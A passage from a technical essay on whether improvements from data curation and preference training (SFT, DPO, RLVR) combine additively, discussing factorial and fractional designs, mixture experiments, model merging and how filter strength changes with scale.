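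Whether the bad text comes with a judgment could explain much of the remaining disagreement. Korbak and colleagues marked toxic sentences as bad, Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful pages to explain the harm, and Lu and colleagues' safety text followed unsafe drafts with critiques. Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs often describe the harmful option before the AI rejects it. All four kinds of text show the model what to avoid instead of only giving it an example to imitate. The raw 4chan posts came without a judgment, and they helped only once a prompt, steering or later training supplied one.

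This is a hypothesis, since no experiment has compared the same harmful text with and without a judgment while also varying preference training. A developer could test it by pretraining one model on clean text alone, one on clean text plus raw toxic posts, and one on clean text plus the same posts followed by criticism. Each model would go through SFT, both with and without DPO, and then a round of harmless finetuning. Measuring toxicity and refusal after every stage would show whether the two expectations apply to different behaviours or to different kinds of text.

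General ability shows much less sign of an interaction. In Li and colleagues' models, DPO raised the error in predicting ordinary web text by 0.11 with clean pretraining data (from 2.60 to 2.71) and by the same amount with 10 percent toxic data (from 2.62 to 2.73). Lu and colleagues' safety text lowered scores on four ability benchmarks by about 0.9 points, and that gap was already there before DPO. But these pretraining changes were meant to alter behaviour, not ability. Developers most often use filters that select better-written or more informative pages, and none of the experiments tests such a filter before and after preference training.

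## Why published recipes seldom test additivity, and what cheaper tests could show

Lu and colleagues' experiment on pretraining text and refusals was a complete test of additivity, with all four models, repeated seeds and an estimate of the interaction. Reports on post-training recipes rarely go that far. The table gives an original count over seven open reports from 2024 to 2026, all on recipes that include preference training:

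| Report | Complete two-by-two designs | Data curation crossed with preference training on and off | Interaction contrast with a standard error | Repeated training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Preference mix and learning rate; preference mix and model size; DPO and RLVR | No | No | For SFT |
| Filtered DPO (2024) | Quality of pairs and algorithm; filter and quality of raw pairs | No | No | Three to five per cell |
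| OLMo 2 (2025) | None | No | No | Up to four with the chosen settings |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | DPO and RLVR; two kinds of preference pairs | No | No | Not in these designs |
| UltraMix (2025) | Coherence filter and task balancing | No | No | No |
| *From SFT to RL* (2026) | Prompt filter and arrangement of batches | No | No | No |
| *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction* (2026) | LoRA or full finetuning, and DPO | No | No | No |

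Six of the seven reports contain at least one complete two-by-two design, so these teams could run such experiments. But none of the teams trained all four models needed to test whether the gains from data curation and preference training add up.

The count covers only these seven reports and cannot show what developers tested privately. Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024) observe in *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* that developers commonly describe the best configurations they found and say little or nothing about the ones they rejected.

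### When the developer only wants the best model

A developer who wants a good model may not care which component made it good. Developers usually pick the best SFT data, keep it fixed, and then pick the best preference data. With five candidates at each stage, this takes five SFT runs and five DPO runs, while testing every combination takes the same five SFT runs but 25 DPO runs.

This search fails when the better SFT dataset depends on whether DPO follows, which is a crossover interaction. For example:

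| | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| **SFT dataset A** | 54 | 58 |
| **SFT dataset B** | 52 | 61 |

The developer picks A because it leads B by 2 points after SFT. DPO then adds 4 points, for a final score of 58. The developer never trains B with DPO, which would have added 9 points and reached 61. The contrast between the two DPO gains is +5.

If the interaction had been smaller, A could still have been the right choice. For example, if B had reached only 57 after DPO, it would have gained more than A but still scored lower. The early choice is wrong only if the interaction favours the losing dataset by more than the winner's lead. An interaction of 1 point in the losing dataset's favour would reverse a lead of half a point, but not a lead of 2 points. When two datasets score about the same after SFT, the developer can therefore take both through DPO, which requires one more DPO run.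 Such reversals do seem to happen, as with the length filter for Olmo 3's preference pairs.

One experiment partly supports developers who skip measuring how much each change contributes. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) compared ways of choosing five settings for very small language models. Each setting had two possible values, which made 32 possible recipes. Each model trained for ten minutes and was scored by the number of bits it needed to encode each byte of new text, so lower was better. A designed experiment on 16 recipes found one that scored 1.0907. A search that changed the recipe step by step and kept the improvements reached 1.0903 in 20 runs. The best scores from five random searches of 16 runs each averaged 1.0906.

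The designed experiment's advantage over the other searches was therefore an estimate of how much each setting contributed, not a better model. It showed that depth and batch size mattered most, and all five winners of the random searches used the smaller value of both. These estimates are useful only to a developer who will later change the recipe, rather than just release the winner.

### The number of models

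Testing every combination of $k$ components requires $2^k$ configurations, or 32 for five components and 1,024 for ten. Each configuration may need several runs to distinguish an interaction from variation between random seeds, and each new SFT model may need its own preference pairs.

But testing all $2^k$ cells takes less training than $2^k$ full runs, because cells can share their early stages. Suppose a developer tests a pretraining filter, an SFT filter and DPO. The eight cells need two pretraining runs, four SFT runs and four DPO runs, since the four cells without DPO are the SFT models.

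The added training time depends mostly on which stage the developer changes. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, taking a second version of the SFT data through all of post-training would add at most 9 days to the original 56, or 16 percent, while a second version of the pretraining data would add all 56. Training time is therefore a strong objection to testing additivity for pretraining filters but a weaker one for SFT curation, at least with one run per cell.

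### Recipes that change during development

Developers may change a recipe every week while they work on it, so scores from different months can't be combined into one experimental design. For example, Lambert and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on an early SFT checkpoint, so those scores do not belong in the same table as scores from their finished models.

The developer can avoid this problem by running the test at the end. Leave-one-out ablations of the finished recipe already provide three of the four cells, so the developer only needs to train one more model, with neither component. The resulting contrast also applies to the recipe the developer will release.

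Another possible remedy is to retrain one reference recipe after every change and correct the older scores by the amount its score has moved. This works only if the change affects every recipe equally. Chavarro Polania moved several recipes from a Windows machine with an A100 processor to a Linux machine with an L40S and trained each for an hour:

| Recipe | Windows, A100 | Linux, L40S | Change |
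|---|---|---|---|
| Best recipe from the designed experiment | 0.984 | 1.036 | +0.052 |
| Deeper recipe of intermediate width | 0.975 | 1.004 | +0.029 |
| Control recipe | 1.002 | 1.011 | +0.010 |

A developer who used the control as the reference would have corrected the other scores by 0.010, but the score of the best recipe from the designed experiment had changed by five times that amount between machines. The control was the worst of the three on one machine and beat that recipe on the other. Every run had a fixed time limit, so the machines may have completed different numbers of training steps. Language-model developers who switch hardware or software halfway through a set of ablations face the same risk, although they usually fix the number of steps rather than the time.

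### Missing cells that outsiders could train

Developers who publish their models and data can leave the test to others. Outsiders already use this material, as Lu and colleagues did with OLMo 2 and AMD's researchers did with Olmo 3. These questions from the earlier experiments remain open:

| Question | Models still missing | New training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Do safety examples in SFT and DPO add in the 8B Tülu 3? | SFT without safety examples, followed by DPO | One SFT run and one DPO run |
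| Do UltraMix's quality and coherence filters add? | DPO on the five combined datasets with neither filter | One DPO run for each SFT model |
| Do on-policy pairs help DPO more than PPO? | PPO with and without on-policy pairs | Two reward models and two PPO runs |
| Does DPO need good SFT examples when the task is to find security flaws? | DPO after SFT on rationalised examples, with the same DPO procedure as the other model | One DPO run and possibly new pairs |
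| Does a pretraining filter for informative pages add to preference training? | All four | Two pretraining runs, then SFT and DPO on each |

Most of these tests need only one or two runs per setting, but researchers outside the original team must first reproduce a published result. If their retrained 8B Tülu 3 scores differently from the published model after DPO, they cannot combine a new fourth result with the three published ones. They then have to score all four models with the same code, and perhaps retrain them all.

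Most outside researchers can't afford the pretraining experiment in the last row, so they would need a developer to release two base models that differ only in the filter.

### Training half of the combinations

When a full design is too expensive, a developer can train a carefully chosen fraction of its cells. This is called a fractional factorial design. Take three components: an SFT filter ($A$), DPO ($B$) and RLVR ($C$), each coded −1 when absent and +1 when present. A full design has eight recipes. The rule $C = AB$ selects four of them, shown here with invented scores:

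| Recipe | $A$: SFT filter | $B$: DPO | $C = AB$: RLVR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR only | −1 | −1 | +1 | 52 |
| Filter only | +1 | −1 | −1 | 54 |
| DPO only | −1 | +1 | −1 | 58 |
| All three | +1 | +1 | +1 | 64 |

The developer estimates the main effect of RLVR by subtracting the average score without RLVR from the average with it, which gives (52 + 64)/2 − (54 + 58)/2 = 2 points. In Yates's convention, the interaction between the filter and DPO is the average score of the recipes with both or neither of these components, minus the average score of those with just one. This is the same calculation on the same scores, so no analysis of these four models can separate the two effects, which statisticians call aliased.

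Two quite different explanations therefore fit the scores exactly:

| | Everything adds | The filter and DPO strengthen each other |
|---|---|---|
| Score with none of the three | 50 | 52 |
| Gain from the filter alone | 4 | 2 |
| Gain from DPO alone | 8 | 6 |
| Gain from RLVR | 2 | 0 |
| Interaction contrast between filter and DPO | 0 | +4 |

Multiplying both sides of $C = AB$ by $A$ gives $AC = B$, because $A^2 = 1$, so DPO's main effect is aliased with the interaction between the filter and RLVR. Likewise, the filter's main effect is aliased with the interaction between DPO and RLVR. The design gives correct main effects only if no two components interact, which is the assumption a test of additivity is supposed to check.

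A fifth model with none of the components would distinguish these two explanations, since it would score 50 under one and 52 under the other. Five models would still not settle every case, because a full description of three components needs eight quantities: an average, three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction.

Half-fractions work better with more components. For five, the rule $E = ABCD$ selects 16 of the 32 recipes. Each main effect is aliased only with a four-way interaction, and each two-way interaction only with a three-way one. If the three-way and four-way interactions are negligible, the 16 scores are just enough to estimate the average, five main effects and ten two-way interactions. The developer still needs repeated runs to estimate the noise.

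Chavarro Polania used this design, but only to find the settings with large main effects. He then repeated all 16 recipes with five seeds at two of the three training times. The table shows how each change affected the number of bits per byte, so positive numbers are losses:

| Change | 2 minutes, one seed | 5 minutes, five seeds | 10 minutes, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batch | +0.185 | +0.082 | +0.035 |
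| More layers | +0.111 | +0.057 | +0.018 |
| Wider layers | +0.111 | +0.044 | +0.006 |
| Higher learning rate | −0.060 | −0.017 | −0.005 |
| Longer final fall in the learning rate | +0.045 | +0.005 | −0.001 |

The last change had no detectable effect at 5 or 10 minutes. To study the interactions, he fixed the batch size and trained all 16 combinations of the other four settings. Depth and width interacted most. At 10 minutes, adding layers raised bits per byte by 0.013 in wide models and 0.004 in narrow ones.

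In this follow-up, the interaction between depth and width was 0.0049 in Yates's convention. That is smaller than the main effect of depth, 0.0084, but larger than the main effects of width, learning rate and the final fall, so Chavarro Polania's description of the interactions as smaller than the main effects does not hold for all of them. The runs also used a fixed seed, so their narrow confidence intervals leave out most of the variation between seeds.

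None of the five settings involved data or preference training, but a recipe developer could work in the same order. A half-fraction design would first identify the two or three components with large effects, and a full factorial design on those would then measure their interactions. The first step could wrongly eliminate a component that has a small main effect but interacts strongly with another, such as a data filter that helps only when preference training follows.

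### Designs for data mixtures

Many curation decisions concern proportions, such as how much code or web text to include. A two-by-two design fits these decisions poorly because the shares must sum to 100 percent, so raising the share of code lowers the share of something else.

Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, apply methods that statisticians developed for recipes of food and chemicals. If $x_i$ is the share of source $i$, their equation for the expected loss of a model trained on the mixture is

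$$E(Y) = \sum_i \beta_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij}x_i x_j$$

The first sum is an average of the losses expected from each source alone, weighted by the shares. The second sum measures departures from that average. The response is a loss, so a negative $\beta_{ij}$ means that mixing sources $i$ and $j$ gives a better result than the weighted average. In a mixture of half $i$ and half $j$, the departure is $\beta_{ij}/4$.

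They fitted this equation to 512 models from an earlier project called RegMix. Each model had a million parameters and trained on a billion tokens from 17 sources, mixed in random proportions. Including the pairwise terms clearly improved the fit. A procedure that removes weak terms left 63 of the 136 possible interactions, and 51 of these were negative. The four largest were between general web text and scientific papers from arXiv (−2.62), biomedical articles (−2.36), legal opinions (−2.31) and computer code (−2.24).

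Mao and Du conclude that web text complements these sources. A simpler explanation is also possible. Because the shares sum to one, the products of the web share $x_w$ with every other share sum to

$$\sum_{j \neq w} x_w x_j = x_w(1-x_w)$$

If the first few percent of web text lower the loss a lot and further web text helps less and less, the loss is convex in $x_w$. The equation can represent this only with negative coefficients on the products of web text with other sources, so the coefficients could be negative even if web text combined no better with arXiv papers than with anything else. Differences between the coefficients are therefore better evidence of complementarity than the fact that they are all negative.

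Mao and Du also ask which mixtures a developer should train on. They use I-optimal designs, which minimise the average variance of predictions over all possible mixtures. The best design depends on whether pairs of sources interact, which the developer does not know yet, so they average the criterion over an equation with interactions and one without. This makes the design "model-robust". Most shares in the resulting design are 0, 50 or 100 percent, so many models train on a single source or on two in equal parts. Choosing the same number of mixtures at random made the average variance about 13 times as high for the equation with interactions.

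In a simulation, these designs ranked new mixtures as well as the original 512 did, with about 25 percent fewer runs. But no one trained models on the new mixtures. The simulation assumed the fitted equation was correct, which favours designs made for that type of equation. Real models trained only on emails or only on legal opinions might behave in ways the equation does not capture.

These experiments cover pretraining data only, but a developer could add preference training to them. Let $P$ be 1 for a model that also goes through DPO and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be a benchmark score. Leaving out the pairwise terms for simplicity,

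$$E(Y) = \sum_i \beta_i x_i + P\sum_i \gamma_i x_i$$

If every $\gamma_i$ has the same value $\gamma$, the second part is $\gamma P$, because the shares sum to one. DPO then adds the same amount for every mixture, so the gains are additive. If $\gamma_i$ is larger for code than for web text, DPO adds more to models trained on more code. Testing this would need no extra pretraining runs, because each base model would be evaluated both with and without DPO. However, very small models might learn too little from DPO for the comparison to be useful.

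### Merging models instead of training on each combination

Na and colleagues divide the data into parts, train one model on each part, and average the parameters of the models whose parts they want to combine. They use the averaged model's error to estimate the error of a model trained on all those parts together. For $n$ parts, this takes $n$ training runs instead of the up to $2^n$ needed to train on every combination.

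All the models started from the same partly trained model, which had seen 42 billion tokens, and most had 130 million parameters. Na and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On text from outside the training sources, the correlation between the perplexities of merged and fully trained models was 0.96 for pairs of parts from scientific papers and 0.99 for pairs from Wikipedia. For pairs of whole fields of study, which differ in size, the best averaging method gave a correlation of 0.98.

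The time saved by merging grows quickly with the number of combinations. The 22 fields of study made 231 possible pairs. Training on every pair would have taken at least 2,688 hours on one processor, but merging took 640. For all pairs of 128 smaller parts, training would take 81,280 hours and merging would still take 640.

These results support merging as a way to rank datasets of equal size. But a test of additivity compares models trained with neither component, one, or both. These combinations have different numbers of parts, and Na and colleagues did not check whether merging works in that case.

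There is also a mathematical reason to doubt it. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting model's parameters, and let $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ be the changes that come from training on parts $A$ and $B$. The merged model is

$$\frac{(\theta_0+\Delta_A)+(\theta_0+\Delta_B)}{2} = \theta_0 + \tfrac12\Delta_A + \tfrac12\Delta_B$$

If the changes are small enough for their effects on the score to be proportional to their size, the merged model gains only half the sum of the separate gains from $A$ and $B$. It would fall short of the additive prediction even if a model trained on both parts matched that prediction exactly. A developer who used a merged model as the fourth cell would find an overlap caused by the averaging.

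A safer design merges the same number of models for every combination. Suppose a developer has raw and curated versions of both a web dataset and a code dataset. The developer trains one model on each of the four versions, then merges each web model with each code model to approximate the four combinations. With $k$ datasets, this takes $2k$ training runs instead of $2^k$. Averaging still shrinks each change, so the developer should fully train at least a few combinations to check that the merged models give similar contrasts and not just a similar ranking.

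Merging is harder to justify for preference training because DPO starts from the SFT model and may use that model's responses. A developer could take the parameter changes from DPO on the original SFT model and add them to the SFT model trained on curated data. This would show whether the changes transfer, but not what DPO would have learned if it had started from the second model.

### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

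The most common way to save compute is to experiment on small models. These experiments can show whether gains add up in large models only if the interaction contrast is about the same at both sizes, which is a stronger requirement than the same recipe performing best at both.

Some evidence suggests that tests on small models can predict results in larger ones. Mao and Du fitted their equation to models with a million parameters and used it to rank 64 mixtures for models with a billion. The correlation with the true ranking was 0.975 with pairwise interactions and 0.879 without them, so the interactions in the small models helped predict the ranking for the large ones. Na and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between merged models with 130 million parameters and fully trained models with 1.1 billion.

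Even if the correlation across many varied mixtures is high, the best few could change order, and the differences between mixtures could shrink without changing the ranking.

The best strength of a filter does change with scale. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a filter called BETR, which ranks web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the closest. The experiments compared four versions that kept 3, 10, 30 or 100 percent of the tokens. The strictest version was best for models trained with about 10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the usual measure of training compute. Keeping 10 percent was best at around 10²², and keeping 30 percent at 10²³ and above. A fitted formula gives the best percentage as

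$$F_{\text{opt}}(C) = 4\times10^{-5}\,C^{0.25}$$

where $C$ is the training compute in FLOPs. Every sixteenfold increase in compute doubles the share of the data worth keeping. The models behind these fits used at most about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so the result for 10²³ is an extrapolation. The rule also assumes that developers increase model size and training data together. When they trained a model of fixed size for longer, the best filter changed much more slowly.

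Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, go further and argue that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and applied five filters that kept between 2 and 50 percent of the sample. They trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, repeating the data as often as was useful. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters than without one, however long it trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered text.

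This is a crossover between filtering and scale. A developer who tested the filters only on the smallest model would have kept a filter that makes a large, long-trained model worse. Even adding documents with their words in random order, which hurt small models, eventually helped larger ones, perhaps because the words that appear together still give some information about the topic.

The finding isn't a reason for developers to stop filtering now, because unfiltered text needed more training to beat filtered text as the collection grew. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens. For the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would beat text from one standard filter at about 10³⁰ FLOPs, roughly 2,000 times their estimate of the largest training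 runs so far. The projection extrapolates to a collection 24,000 times as large as any they tested.

BETR's developers assumed an unlimited supply of text, while Mohri and colleagues assumed a limited supply that the model has to reread. Both groups found that filters should become less strict as compute grows. Neither group tested post-training, so their results don't show whether preference training would change the best filter at any scale.

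Training time can reverse a result, just as model size can. In Chavarro Polania's experiments, the best recipe after ten minutes scored 1.089 (lower is better), and a deeper recipe of intermediate width scored 1.096. After an hour, the deeper recipe was ahead, with 0.975 against 0.984. It also had more parameters (about 50 million, compared with 40 million), and larger models often need longer training before their advantage shows.

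These results mean that a small experiment on data curation and preference training may test the wrong filter. Suppose that keeping 3 percent of the data suits a small model and that the filter's gains overlap with those from DPO, giving a contrast of −2. The developer of a large model would keep 30 percent, and that filter could give quite a different contrast. The developer should choose the filter for the intended scale before testing how it combines with DPO, even if a stricter filter would give the small models better scores.

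Running the same four cells at two or three model sizes would show whether the contrast changes with scale. If it stays near −2 as the models grow, the developer has some reason to expect a similar value in the final model. If it moves from −2 to −1 to 0, the small models are a poor guide to the final model, and extrapolating a straight line from three noisy contrasts would be hardly better. For SFT curation, the developer can then train the missing cells at full size, since this repeats only post-training. For a pretraining filter, that would usually cost too much, so the trend across smaller models may be the only evidence available.
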